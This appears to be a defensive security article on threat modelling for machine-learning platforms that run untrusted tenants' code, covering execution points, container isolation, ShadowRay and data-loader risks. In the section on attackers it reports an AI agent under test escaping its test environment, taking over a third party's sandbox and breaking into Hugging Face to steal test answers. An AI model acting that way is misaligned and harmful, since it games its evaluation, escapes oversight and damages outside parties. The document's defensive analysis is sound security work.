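# Threat modelling for machine-learning platforms that run code, models and jobs from untrusted users

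## Platforms that run what their users submit

A machine-learning platform is a shared computing service where people store models and datasets, train new models and deploy finished ones. Some platforms are public websites, others are cloud products, and many are internal to a single company. Much of the software they run comes from their users. Training scripts are programs, notebooks combine code with notes, and even a model file can contain code that runs when someone opens it. Running all of this on its own machines is the service the operator provides.

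A threat model of a platform that runs what its users submit sets out what the operator is protecting, from whom, how an attacker could get at it and what the operator does about it. In one such attack in July 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on a processing worker of the company's public model-sharing service, and the intruder moved from there into several internal clusters.

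### The kinds of platform

On any of these platforms, a submission is anything a user hands over, such as a repository, model file, dataset, notebook, container image, configuration file or job. A job is a program that the platform runs for a tenant, and a tenant is a user or organisation whose work and data the operator should keep separate from everyone else's. Workers are the platform's own background processes for previewing, converting, scanning or building submissions.

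A model hub is a public library of models and datasets, which users upload and download as repositories. The hub also processes the files it stores. For example, the page for a dataset on Hugging Face includes a table of the dataset's contents. Hugging Face's *Server infrastructure* explains that the table can appear at once because workers carry out queued tasks ahead of time and save the results in a database. One task reads the first 100 rows, and another downloads the whole dataset and converts it to Parquet, a compact file format for tables. The hub's machines therefore open files uploaded by strangers without waiting for a visitor to request them.

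Hosted inference services run trained models on new input. The user supplies a model or picks one from a hub, and the platform loads it and answers queries at a web address.

A notebook server gives each user a browser page for writing code and running it on the operator's machines. JupyterHub, a common open-source notebook server, is intended for "modestly sized groups of semi-trusted users", according to its *Security Overview*. Its default configuration is not suitable for untrusted users.

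A shared training cluster is a group of machines that runs long jobs for many tenants, often on costly graphics processors. Many clusters run on Kubernetes, an open-source system for managing programs across machines. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* distinguishes two main ways of sharing a cluster. In the first, teams within one organisation share it, with some trust between them and often with direct access to its controls. In the second, a vendor runs copies of its own application for many customers, who never touch the cluster. A public machine-learning platform mixes the two, because its tenants supply the programs, as internal teams do, but are strangers to each other. The closest match is a self-service arrangement in *Tenant Isolation*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, where the operator assumes from the start that tenants run untrusted code.

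An internal company platform combines several of these functions for the firm's own staff. *From MLOps to MLOops*, a 2024 study by the software-security company JFrog, covered six popular open-source products of this type and led to the publication of more than 20 vulnerabilities. In the default configuration of three of the products (Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow), anyone who could reach the platform over the network could run code on it. An operator who assumes that internal users can be trusted is relying on a network boundary that the product does not enforce.

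### From upload to prediction

Suppose a tenant uploads an image classifier and wants it to answer queries. A web front end checks the tenant's login and writes the files to storage. Workers may then scan or convert them. Next the tenant adds the classifier to a model registry, a catalogue that tracks versions so that colleagues and automated pipelines can fetch the right one.

Seldon Core, for example, deploys a model by converting it into a container image, a package holding a program and the files it needs. An image registry stores these images. Running an image creates a container, an isolated group of processes that shares the operating-system kernel of its machine, called a node. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which is why the Kubernetes project considers containers the weaker boundary.

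The control plane is the set of services that schedule jobs, issue credentials and configure the platform. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* describes a scheduler in the control plane that picks a node for each new workload, and an agent on the node that makes sure the containers are running. The serving program inside the container then opens the model file. With many common formats, of which Python's pickle is the best known, opening the file can execute code that its author put there. The container then serves predictions through a web interface.

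The container may also need credentials to fetch data or call other services. A workload identity is the account a job or worker uses to make these calls. In Kubernetes, this is a service account, and every workload receives the credentials of one by default, according to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*. The default account has very few permissions, but it becomes a concern when an operator grants it more so that jobs can do useful work.

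Software on a cloud machine can often also get credentials from the metadata service, a local address that provides configuration data. AWS notes that only software running on the machine can reach this address, and on Google Cloud a virtual machine can query it without additional authorization. Both arrangements are sensible when the operator chose all the software on the machine, but a machine-learning platform also runs software from its tenants.

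### An invented platform

The running example is a hypothetical platform with 2,000 tenants on 40 shared nodes, or 50 per node. It previews datasets, hosts notebooks and serves models. All jobs pull their container images from one registry and use the same storage credential.

All of this is plausible. A small team that needs to launch quickly could well issue one storage credential instead of 2,000, and the platform would still work.

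### Four questions and a diagram

Adam Shostack developed the four questions that organise most current threat modelling. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) has a team ask, in order, what it is working on, what can go wrong, what it is going to do about each problem, and whether it did a good job.

The first question uses "working on" to keep a team focused on the part of the system it can still change easily, because "building" could lead the team to reopen everything. The third question avoids the word "fix" because a team may also remove the feature, accept the risk or transfer it to someone else. The last question covers both whether the work was effective and whether it was worth the time.

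Teams usually answer the first question with a data-flow diagram. It shows the people and outside systems that interact with the platform, the processes that handle data, the stores that hold it and the flows between them. The team draws trust boundaries across the flows wherever data or control passes between parties it trusts differently. In the example platform, one flow runs from a tenant's browser through the front end to storage, then to a preview worker and the cached preview. Another runs from the control plane to a node, where a container starts, pulls a model from storage and begins to answer queries.

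For the second question, many teams use STRIDE, a checklist that goes back to work by Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg at Microsoft in 1999. The letters stand for six kinds of threat, and a team can check each element of the diagram for each one.

| Category | What the attacker does | A case on the example platform |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Poses as another user or program | A job calls storage, which cannot tell it from any other tenant's job |
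| Tampering | Changes data or code without permission | A job with write access to the image registry replaces an image that other tenants run |
| Repudiation | Denies an action that no record can pin on anyone | Files disappear, and the storage log shows only the shared credential |
| Information disclosure | Reads what should be private | A notebook user opens another tenant's training data |
| Denial of service | Makes the system unavailable | One job exhausts the memory of a node that 50 tenants use |
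| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights beyond those granted | Code in a preview worker takes control of its node |

Half of these cases come from the single storage credential. The exercise typically shows one convenient decision creating threats under several headings. STRIDE helps a team find threats, but it does not rank them or specify where the attacker starts. Shostack, who has written a book on STRIDE, still holds that people should be able to do threat modelling without knowing it.

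### Why the web-application picture fails

Customers of an online shop send it data, such as names, addresses and search terms, and the shop's own code decides what to do with it. A large part of web security consists of preventing such data from being treated as instructions, and some of the worst failures occur when an attacker finds a bug that allows this. The natural place for the main trust boundary is between the internet and the operator's servers.

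Users of a machine-learning platform routinely supply instructions for it to run, so an attacker may need only an ordinary account and a submission, rather than a bug, to get code running. If the threat model's diagram has a single trust boundary at the platform's entry point, every notebook and model server falls on the trusted side, along with the control plane and storage. The diagram also needs a boundary around each place where a tenant's code can execute. The most important flows are those from these places to the rest of the platform.

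JFrog distinguishes implementation vulnerabilities, which are ordinary mistakes that a vendor can patch, from inherent vulnerabilities, which follow from the formats and processes themselves. For example, some model formats allow code to run when a model is loaded. Inherent vulnerabilities have no patch, so an operator who promptly installs every update can still end up running untrusted code.

Early lists of machine-learning threats focused on how a company's own models might fail. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists eleven deliberate attacks, and in most of them the attacker sends crafted queries to a model or contaminates its training data. Two of the attacks, compromising a model on its way to a user and using conventional software exploits, are closer to the present subject, but none of the eleven begins with a customer whose program the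 operator has agreed to run. That focus is reasonable for a company assessing its own models, but it makes the list a poor starting point for a platform that hosts other people's models.

More recently, Smith and Ingram (2025) take a broader view in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, covering model files, data, software, run-time environments and hardware. They argue that conventional security assessments often miss the risks specific to AI, which seems right. They also argue that attackers are shifting from older goals, such as gaining privileges and moving through a network, towards manipulating a model's outputs. This fits an organisation defending one important model better than it fits a shared platform. On the example platform, attackers still gain more from the older goals, because an attacker whose job can read everyone's storage doesn't need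 to manipulate a model's outputs.

### Three directions of harm

Hostile code on a platform can harm different people, and it helps to consider each case separately because a defence against one may do nothing against another.

When a user attacks the platform, the hostile job targets the node, the control plane or the operator's credentials, and the operator bears the harm. The standard example is a container escape, in which the attacker exploits a flaw to get out of the container and gains access to the host system, including all its processes and files.

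One tenant can harm another without involving the operator's own systems. JFrog compared two model-serving systems that both used containers but differed in whether the containers separated tenants. In KServe, a malicious model ran in an environment well isolated from the others, and code execution alone did not give the researchers access to other models or datasets. Seldon Core loaded all the models into the same container, so a malicious model could copy the others or alter them to return the attacker's answers to other people's queries, without escaping the container.

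When a publisher attacks a downloader, the code runs on the downloader's laptop or server, and the hub may store the file without ever opening it. Smith and Ingram report that more than 100 malicious models were found on Hugging Face in early 2024, and that models exploiting the same weakness were still being found a year later, despite new safeguards. Better isolation on the hub's own nodes would not have protected the people who downloaded them.

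One model file can do harm in all of these directions, depending on who opens it. Harm to the platform also tends to become harm to its tenants, because an attacker who controls a node can usually reach the tenants on it, and one who controls the control plane can reach all of them. If the attacker can also write to the stored models, they can pass hostile code to people who trusted an honest publisher.

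## Choosing where the attacker starts

Before a team can work out what an attacker might do, it has to decide on the attacker's starting position, meaning the accounts, credentials and running code the attacker already controls. This choice affects which parts of the platform the team examines. It will spend most of its time on the login page if it assumes the attacker has not logged in, but if it assumes the attacker can already run code in a notebook, it will soon ask why that notebook has access to every user's storage.

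### Who might attack, and with what

On the example platform, seven kinds of people and programs could bring in hostile code or do similar damage. The table lists what each starts with, before exploiting any flaw.

| Attacker | Holds on day one | Where hostile code first runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-registered trial user | A free account, a small quota and possibly a false name | The user's own notebook or served model, or a worker that previews an upload |
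| Paying tenant | A larger quota, longer jobs and a payment record | The same places, on a larger scale |
| Holder of a stolen token | Everything the token's owner may do, under the owner's name | The owner's jobs, next to the owner's data |
| Hijacked maintainer | Write access to a model or package that others already use | The jobs of everyone who loads the next version |
| Careless contributor | An honest account and a file from a stranger | The contributor's own job |
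| AI agent acting through an account | The account's permissions and the capacity for thousands of actions | Wherever the account can submit something |
| Employee with operator access | Rights over the control plane and knowledge of how it works | Anywhere, though the employee may not need to run a job at all |

A hijacked maintainer is an honest person who maintains a popular model or package but whose account someone else has taken over. A careless contributor also means no harm, but uses a model or package without checking it and so runs a stranger's code under a trusted name. Vetting probably works best on paying tenants, who must provide a means of payment and have a service to lose. It does little about stolen tokens, because the person using the token is not the person the operator vetted.

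The newest entry is the AI agent, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion. Its investigators worked from a log of more than 17,000 events and at first didn't know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI said that it had been running a cybersecurity test on an unreleased model with its guardrails turned off, and that the model had broken out of the test environment and into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

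This intrusion began with a submission, so a list of attackers organised by starting position covers it, whereas a list organised by motive, with entries for criminals, rivals and angry customers, would probably have missed it.

One attacker can also try several starting positions at once. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes attackers who use agent frameworks, software that lets an AI model plan and carry out an intrusion. Such an attacker will try stolen cloud keys, public sign-up pages, openly readable storage and build systems that cloud accounts trust, across many organisations. McCarthy and Ramati, who work at the cloud-security company Wiz, linked one such campaign to more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November 2026, with varying confidence. Closing trial registration would remove only one of these routes.

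Employees with operator access need a separate analysis. In October 2026 an intruder used credentials from a cloud account associated with Qubole, a data platform, to enter its customers' cloud environments. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) explains that the customers had created roles that trusted Qubole's account. By taking on these roles, the intruder could read stored data and collect secrets. An employee with the same credentials could have done the same, and isolating jobs from one another does not protect against an attacker who starts with those credentials.

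### A test from a trial account

The weakest position in the table is the self-registered trial user. Praetorian's *Beyond Prompt Injection* describes a red-team exercise in which a security firm's testers were hired to act as attackers starting from this position. The platform let anyone register, gave each user a separate cloud environment and made finished models available through a web interface that required a login. The testers set out to learn what an adversary could do with only a trial account.

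Praetorian's testers deployed a model that could fetch code from elsewhere on request and run it in its container. From outside, this looked like a model processing an input. The testers then installed remote-control software in the container and found that it could reach internal services and databases that should have been closed to customers. Praetorian concluded that the boundary between customer environments and the company's internal network was either badly built or missing. The testers also warned that an attacker could have planted further backdoors in the underlying cloud systems, which would have survived the deletion of the trial account.

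This is a single test of an unnamed platform, reported by a company that sells such tests, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The platform was meant to run the testers' code, but it let the container reach too much afterwards. Someone using a threat model that places the attacker outside the login page would have looked for a flaw in the registration and deployment steps, and might well have found none.

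Praetorian advises operators to assume that all users are adversaries. It argues only that some percentage of accounts will try something malicious, and that operators should design isolation with those accounts in mind.

### The insider-start assumption

The insider-start assumption is the rule that analysis begins with the attacker already running code inside a job or worker. The argument for it is short:

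1. The platform runs submissions by design.
2. The operator cannot vet some submitters, and attackers can impersonate others.
3. Therefore hostile code will at some time run inside the platform.

The strength of the conclusion depends on the number of tenants. Suppose each tenant has a probability p of introducing hostile code in a given year, whether deliberately, through a stolen token or by loading someone else's malicious model. If the n tenants are independent, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

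For the example platform, n is 2,000. If p is one in 1,000, the probability is about 86% a year. If p is one in 10,000, it is 18% a year and about 63% over five years. For a team of 20 with a p of one in 1,000, it is only 2% a year.

These values of p are invented, and real tenants are not independent, because one poisoned package can affect hundreds of them at once. This makes years without an incident more likely and the other years worse. Even so, the operator of a large public platform could plan on never running hostile code only if p were extremely small.

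The insider-start assumption is compatible with most jobs being harmless and with vetting being useful. Vetting lowers p, but it does not limit what a hostile job can read or change once it is running. The assumption makes a team examine that access. On the example platform, the team would write "the attacker is running code in a notebook" at the top of the page and would first have to explain the shared storage credential.

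In ordinary security usage, an insider threat is an employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access, whereas the "insider" in "insider-start" refers to the location of the code. A trial user on another continent has no connection with the company, but their notebook runs on its machines. An operator can guard against a rogue administrator by requiring a second person's approval for sensitive actions and keeping logs that the administrator cannot alter, but to guard against a malicious notebook, the operator needs to limit what notebooks can reach.

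The insider-start assumption gives the attacker a specific starting position and doesn't require any defence to have failed. A hostile trial user who opens a notebook, for example, hasn't broken into anything or done anything that should trigger an alarm. A team can reproduce this position exactly by opening a notebook and looking around. The more general advice to "assume breach", which means planning as if an intruder had already got in, is sound, but it leaves open where the intruder is and suggests that some defence has failed.

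A complete threat model also includes attackers who start elsewhere, such as an outsider who exploits a bug in the web front end or an intruder who begins with the operator's own credentials, as in the Qubole case.

### Whether an internal platform can trust its staff

The case for the assumption is weaker on a company's internal platform. The operator knows everyone who submits jobs, and the company can dismiss anyone who misuses the platform. Isolating teams on separate clusters also leaves expensive graphics processors idle when one team has no work, and extra checks delay the start of each job. *Securing Machine Learning Platforms*, from the newsletter treebeardtech, lists security among the marks of a good platform, but also argues that a company should be able to add developers, contractors and customers without burdensome new processes. That is a fair demand, because engineers who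 find the official platform too slow may move their work somewhere less safe.

Trusting a colleague is different from trusting everything that runs under the colleague's name. Someone may have stolen their credentials, or their job may install a poisoned dependency, a software package that an attacker has inserted hostile code into. The company's judgement of the colleague's character doesn't help in either case.

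Stolen credentials are plentiful. *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the thefts took ten days. At least nine AI developer platforms disclosed security incidents in October 2026 (Read and McCarthy, 2026, *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*). Three of them, Fireworks AI, Zeabur and Lightning AI, attributed their incidents to attackers gaining access to credentials, and Zeabur is shutting down as a result. Lightning AI had been attacked earlier through its software supply chain. By late November, McCarthy and Ramati had counted another twenty related disclosures.

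Attackers can also use stolen keys before the owners know about the theft. In two cases that Read and McCarthy examined, keys taken from a platform were tested within 30 minutes of the reported access. Someone later used one of the keys to make about 800,000 calls to Amazon's hosted AI models in 30 hours, before the owner's side stopped it.

The October list shows that an attacker can get in without any customer or employee turning hostile, which undermines the claim that a platform is trustworthy if its users are. It does not show how often attackers impersonate employees on internal platforms, because the listed platforms serve outside customers, most of the investigations were unfinished when Read and McCarthy wrote, and not every company blamed credentials. Railway suspected a weakness in its build infrastructure, Warp an outside supplier and OpenCode an old system.

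Trusting submitters is still reasonable in some cases, most clearly for a small team whose jobs can reach only what every member is already allowed to read and change. If five colleagues share one project's data on their own cluster, isolating their jobs from one another protects very little, because an attacker who steals one colleague's login gets the same data either way. The team should still use short-lived credentials, take its packages from a source it controls and keep the cluster off the open internet.

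Strict isolation becomes more worthwhile when the company adds a contractor, a second project with confidential data or a model that serves customers, because a hostile job could then reach things that its submitter could not. Even where strict isolation is too expensive, removing a credential that jobs don't need usually takes little work and doesn't slow anyone down.

### What developers declare about their users

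Many developers of machine-learning software state publicly whom they expect to use it. An operator can read these statements as lists of protections the software does not provide.

Kinetic, a tool for running Python functions on a company's Google Cloud machines, has one of the frankest threat models. According to its *Security and Threat Model*, Kinetic "treats every user who can submit jobs as a trusted user" and does not sandbox, restrict or monitor their code. The threat model explicitly excludes stolen credentials, container escapes and malicious insiders, defined as authorised users who write hostile code. On an internal platform, a hostile tenant can therefore be an employee.

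Kinetic does defend against an attacker who can write to the storage where jobs wait but cannot start jobs. When a user submits a job, Kinetic computes a cryptographic hash of its main files, a short value that changes if the files change, and the cluster checks the hash before opening them. But every job can read that storage, including any passwords or keys that users have chosen to forward to their own jobs. This may not matter to a team that already shares its secrets, but it would be a serious leak on a platform whose tenants are strangers to each other.

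The developers of Ray, an open-source framework for spreading a program over many machines, also expect trusted code and a safe network. Ray's *Security* warns that anyone who can connect to its dashboard, job service or client service can run code on the cluster. Ray does not try to isolate jobs in a cluster from each other or control what individual developers may do there. Since version 2.52.0, operators have been able to require a token for access, but the developers describe this as an additional layer and still call for a controlled network.

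Other projects concentrate on the model. The TensorFlow project describes models as programs and warns that any tenant who provides one can execute code within the service. Operators therefore have to keep tenants from reading each other's data and from running models under another tenant's identity. The project leaves the design of this isolation to the operator and does not treat its absence as a vulnerability in TensorFlow, so operators will not get a security notice about it.

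Apache Spark's *Spark ML Model Security* compares loading an untrusted model to running a program downloaded from the internet. Spark processes data across many machines, so one malicious model may execute on several of them. The document extends the comparison to the other major machine-learning libraries, including PyTorch, and places final responsibility on the organisation that deploys the model. The security policy distributed with PyTorch 2.6.0 also equates running an untrusted model with running untrusted code.

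Default settings can reveal the same expectations. PyTorch makes operators of TorchServe, its model server, responsible for preventing models in shared memory from accessing each other's data. By default, the server requires a token and does not let users add or delete models after it has started. These defaults suit an operator who chooses all the models in advance. If the operator changes them so that tenants can add their own models, the threat model needs to change to cover these new submitters.

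JupyterHub's developers intend its default configuration for semi-trusted users because the hub and its users' notebook servers share one web domain. Many of the browser protections that normally keep websites apart therefore do not apply between them. An administrator can make the hub suitable for untrusted users, but this takes more work and particular care to protect users from each other.

All of these projects leave at least part of the isolation to the operator. The example platform's 2,000 tenants are strangers to each other, which would contradict the default assumptions of most of these projects. For each software component, the operator should note which statement the platform contradicts and identify what will supply the missing protection.

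### ShadowRay

Attackers have taken over Ray clusters where nobody supplied it. Researchers at the security company Oligo revealed the campaign in March 2024 and named it ShadowRay. Operators had made the job service reachable from the internet, and it accepted programs without a login. The attackers started with less access than anyone in the table, without even a trial account, but could run code on the cluster after one request. They mined cryptocurrency, stole secrets and copied data. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks, lists theft of computing power and exposure of sensitive data among the campaign's aims.

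The underlying behaviour is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2023-48022, but Ray's maintainers dispute the entry. They regard the behaviour as a design feature that is safe on a trusted network, and there is no specific version to upgrade to. treebeardtech argues that the affair is more complicated than an oversight by either the developers or the users. That seems right. The maintainers described their software accurately and warned operators how to run it, but nothing in the software stopped thousands of them from running it in a way that the description ruled out.

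*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, by different attackers, that became public in November 2025. The attackers first sent small jobs that made any server able to run them report back, which gave them a list of usable targets. They then submitted larger jobs and used Ray's own scheduler to place a copy on every working machine in a cluster. When an attempt failed, they used the error messages in Ray's job logs to correct it.

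The attackers put much of their effort into remaining unnoticed. They limited their programs to about 60% of a cluster's processing power, gave them the names of ordinary system processes and hid their use of graphics processors from Ray's monitoring. They also shut down rival groups' mining programs. They distributed their software from the code-hosting site GitLab, which removed their account on 5 November. By 10 November they were using GitHub, and when that repository disappeared on 17 November, they created another the same day.

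The attackers needed no further vulnerability to spread through a cluster, because they used the scheduler as any other user would. Once a job was running, the operator had no boundary left inside the cluster to rely on.

The size of the problem is less certain. Lumelsky and Elbaz counted a few thousand exposed Ray servers at the time of the first campaign and more than 200,000 in November 2025, with 230,000 as their highest figure. Some of these are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or already compromised. The most recent report is the description of a talk at a June 2026 conference held by OWASP (2026), a non-profit organisation for software security. It describes the campaign as still active and growing, with a roughly tenfold increase in observed exploitation and more than 230,000 exposed endpoints.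 The endpoint figure matches the one from seven months earlier, so it may not be a new count.

Some vendors now supply the protection that Ray's developers left to operators. OpenShift AI 3.0, Red Hat's machine-learning platform, puts Ray clusters in a controlled network environment by default. A closed network and a token check can keep outsiders away from a cluster, but they do not separate tenants who share it. Ray still recommends separate clusters for workloads that need to be isolated from each other.

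## Listing every place where a submission can execute

A team that adopts the insider-start assumption supposes that the attacker's code is already inside a job or worker, so it needs a list of the jobs and workers where that code could be. Each entry is an execution point, a place where opening, building, loading or running a submission can cause its author's instructions to execute. Notebooks and training jobs are easy to list because they obviously run code. Teams more often miss programs they think of as handling data.

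*Hugging Face Hacked* (Chizhik, 2026) compares data pipelines with the servers that software companies use to build and test code. Companies know that a build server executes code, so they give it limited permissions and a controlled network. A data pipeline may execute outsiders' code just as readily, but its operators think of it as data processing and don't apply those controls.

### Six questions for each submission

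The team starts from the types of submission that the platform accepts and follows each one from upload to deletion. Every time something opens the submission, the team writes down the answers to six questions:

1. Which component opens it?
2. At what moment?
3. With which parser or interpreter?
4. Under which workload identity?
5. On which network?
6. Can a user trigger this without anyone's review?

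The third answer should name the library and its version, because "the preview service reads it" is too vague to check. The team has to repeat the question whenever a component passes part of the submission to another program. For example, a harmless parser may read a configuration file, but a value from that file may then go to a much more powerful program.

On the example platform, all the background workers run under one account, and all the jobs share one storage credential. The table gives the main execution point for each type of submission. A full inventory would have a row for every component that opens a submission.

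| Submission | Opened by, and when | Parser or interpreter | Identity | Network | Who can trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository files | Malware scanner, after every upload | Archive unpackers and document parsers | Worker account | Internal | Any tenant |
| Model files | Model server, at every start or restart | Model-loading library | Job account | Internal and internet | Any tenant |
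| Model configuration | Model server, just before it loads the model | JSON parser, then a template engine and Python's import system | Job account | Internal and internet | Any tenant |
| Datasets | Preview worker, after every upload and whenever a preview is missing | Table, image and audio decoders | Worker account | Internal | Any tenant, or any visitor if the preview is missing |
| Notebooks | Notebook server, when a user runs a cell | Python, then the user's browser for the output | Job account | Internal and internet | Any tenant |
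| Container build files | Build worker, when a tenant requests an image | Command shell | Worker account | Internal and internet | Any tenant |
| Job specifications | Control plane, on submission, then the node's agent | YAML parser, then the scheduler | Control plane's own account | Internal | Any tenant |
| Dependency lists | Dependency checker on upload, then the build worker | Package installer | Worker account | Internal and internet | Any tenant |

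The worker account appears in four rows. The build worker needs to write to the container registry, and because the preview worker shares its account, it can write there too. A flaw in the preview worker's image decoder could let an attacker replace the container images that 2,000 tenants run. The team can see this risk from the table before anyone finds such a flaw, and can give each worker its own account.

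### Workers that open files by themselves

Hugging Face's dataset previews come from a service called the dataset viewer. The project's *Developer guide* explains that the hub notifies the viewer whenever someone creates, updates or deletes a dataset. After a creation or update, the viewer queues a job, which a worker picks up without human review. One of these jobs, according to Hugging Face, lists the dataset's splits (named parts such as training and test data) and creates another job for each, so a single upload can start several jobs.

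Other conveniences add more execution points. A thumbnail worker has to decode images, often with old libraries in which a malformed file can corrupt memory. Format conversion may read an entire file when the preview needed only the first rows, so a harmless-looking preview is little evidence that conversion is safe. Search indexing also reads everything. Hugging Face's viewer generates search results on demand, so a visitor's query can start the processing.

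During automatic evaluation, the platform loads a submitted model and scores it on test questions. If the questions are programming tasks, the platform also runs the programs the model writes, so the model's author can get code executed either when the model loads or when those programs run. The security company Elastic reports that the AI agent behind the July 2026 intrusion had earlier taken over a third party's sandbox for running code in cybersecurity tests.

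The malware scanner belongs on the list as well. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says the company runs every file in a repository through ClamAV, an open-source scanner, at each commit. To inspect the files users upload, ClamAV has to unpack archives and parse dozens of formats. ClamAV (2026) fixed ten catalogued vulnerabilities in a release on 18 November. Four could let crafted input corrupt the scanner's memory, one could make it read beyond a buffer, and the other five could exhaust its processing time, storage or stack. A release in July had fixed a memory bug that affected versions as far back as 2004.

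Attackers can sometimes turn memory corruption into code execution, although the release notes describe only the flaws and no working attacks. Operators should still scan uploads, because scanning catches known malware. But the scanner only needs to read one file and return a verdict, so its credentials should allow nothing else.

Dependency checkers carry a more direct risk. pip-audit looks up Python packages in databases of known vulnerabilities. To find all the dependencies of the packages in a list, it may have to do much of the work of installing them, which can include running their code. Its developers call auditing a list functionally equivalent to installing it, and warn: "If you wouldn't pip install it, you should not pip audit it." The tool can skip this step if the list gives an exact version and a cryptographic hash for every package, so a platform could require such lists from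 its tenants.

### How data becomes instructions

Datasets and configuration files can carry instructions through features that work as their developers intended. Three of these features are common on machine-learning platforms.

HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets, allows a file to record the path of an external file that holds the raw values. A preview worker looks up that path in its own file system, so a tenant can name any file the worker can read, and the worker may show that file's contents in the preview as if they were data.

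Heber (2026), who directs the organisation that maintains HDF5, points out that the format's library runs none of the attacker's code when this happens and behaves as documented. This is therefore not strictly code execution, but it belongs in the inventory because the file's author chooses what the worker opens, and the worker's files may include passwords and source code that help with the next step of an attack. Heber advises operators to give such readers minimal file access and to reject external storage unless they need it. The same caution applies to links, to datasets assembled from several files and to plugins, which the library loads as code. A tool that inspects files should report these references without following them.

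**A configuration value passed to a template engine** can execute if the engine treats it as the template. A template engine fills in the blanks in text. Jinja2, a popular engine for Python, can also evaluate expressions written in the blanks, including function calls, so a tenant whose value is used as the template can have it evaluate any expressions they write. If the operator writes the template and the tenant supplies only a value, this is normally safe because the engine inserts the value as text.

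A developer can create this problem by adding a convenience, such as placeholders in a dataset's configuration that let one line describe a hundred file names. If the configuration is written in YAML, a plain format for settings, a team that examines only the YAML parser will record it as harmless. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's timeline, according to which the intruder used both an HDF5 reference and a Jinja2 template against the same data loader.

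**A loader that imports code.** Some datasets with an unusual structure come with a script to read them. JFrog described how Hugging Face's Datasets library would look for a Python script named after the repository and run it by default. Since version 2.20.0, the caller has had to set a flag to allow this, so the inventory should record the library's version and how each worker sets the flag. The safeguard may still fail. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports three vulnerabilities in another Hugging Face library that let a malicious model repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

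Chizhik suggests searching a pipeline's source code for the Python functions that execute text or import modules, and for notebooks that the pipeline runs automatically. This is a good way to find loaders that import code, but it would probably miss a template engine inside a library and would miss an HDF5 reference, so the team also needs to read the documentation of each format it accepts. Chizhik acknowledges that banning all supplied code would hurt researchers, who share scripts with their data so that others can reproduce the results. The proposed compromise is to list every active loader and template, allow those that the team maintains and block the rest.

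### Job specifications

A job specification defines how the control plane should run a job. Tenants need to set some of its fields, such as the amount of memory. They can use other fields to request access to part of the node or someone else's permissions, and if the control plane grants the request, they don't need to exploit anything.

| Request | What the tenant gains |
|---|---|
| A host mount | Access to files on the node, possibly including other tenants' data |
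| Privileged mode | A container without most of its security mechanisms |
| The node's process or network namespace | A view of other programs on the node, or use of its network connections |
| A chosen image | Any program in the registry, possibly another tenant's private one |
| A named service account | Everything that account may do |

In Kubernetes, a specification describes a pod, a group of one or more containers that run together. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* sets out a Baseline policy that forbids host mounts, privileged mode and sharing the node's namespaces. If one container breaks these rules, the whole pod fails the check. The stricter Restricted policy is meant for lower-trust users, among others. It permits only certain types of storage volume, and some software will not work under it, according to the document.

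Neither policy controls which image or service account a tenant may name. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that anyone allowed to create workloads in a namespace (a named division of a cluster) implicitly gains access to its secrets and storage volumes and can run a pod as any of its service accounts. If the example platform keeps jobs and workers in one namespace, a tenant who can edit a notebook's specification can name the worker account and write to the image registry without attacking a worker.

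A control plane that refuses only the best-known dangerous requests may still grant a dangerous combination of others. In *AI/ML Services Attack Surface*, senyuuri recounts how researchers at Wiz submitted a training job to SAP AI Core, a commercial platform. Its admission controller, the component that checks specifications before the cluster accepts them, rejected jobs that would run as root. But it let a job see the processes of other containers in its pod and run under any other user ID. One of those containers held the proxy that enforced the network restrictions. The researchers ran their job under the proxy's user ID, which was exempt from the restrictions, and gained unrestricted access to the network. Both requests would also have passed the Restricted policy, which requires a non-root user without specifying which one and does not cover process sharing within a pod.

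A job can also receive too much access without requesting any. According to senyuuri, researchers found that custom training jobs on Google's Vertex AI ran under a Google-created identity that could read and write every storage bucket. The customer who submitted the job had far narrower rights. The inventory's identity column should therefore record the account a job runs under, which may differ from the submitter's.

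The control plane has to refuse these requests itself, before the job starts, because by then the node has already granted them. Hiding the dangerous fields in a web form isn't enough, since a tenant can send a specification directly. The simplest safe design is probably to let tenants supply a few values, such as a script, a memory limit and an image from an approved list, and have the control plane write the rest of the specification.

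### How an inventory goes wrong

A team that listed only public endpoints for Hugging Face's dataset viewer would include the main internet-facing server, which has no need to open a dataset, and miss the workers behind it, which have already opened the dataset. A team would make a similar mistake if it stopped at the upload service. On the example platform, that service checks the tenant's login and copies the file into storage without looking inside. If the team marks the file as "checked" at this point, its list will leave out the scanner, the preview worker and everything later.

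Retries are easy to overlook because they seem to concern only reliability. In February 2023, the viewer's developers noted on their issue tracker that it never skipped a job on the grounds that an earlier run had failed, even though the same commit would give the same result. Hugging Face closed the issue within two weeks. The developers were worried about wasted time and resources, but a retry also gives an attacker another attempt, and a crash that looks like the result of a damaged file may be an exploit that nearly worked.

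Caching affects when a submission executes. In another tracker entry, Hugging Face recorded that, at the time, a request for a dataset's first rows triggered new processing if the cache had no entry for it. Under such a design, a visitor can cause a worker to open a file long after it was uploaded.

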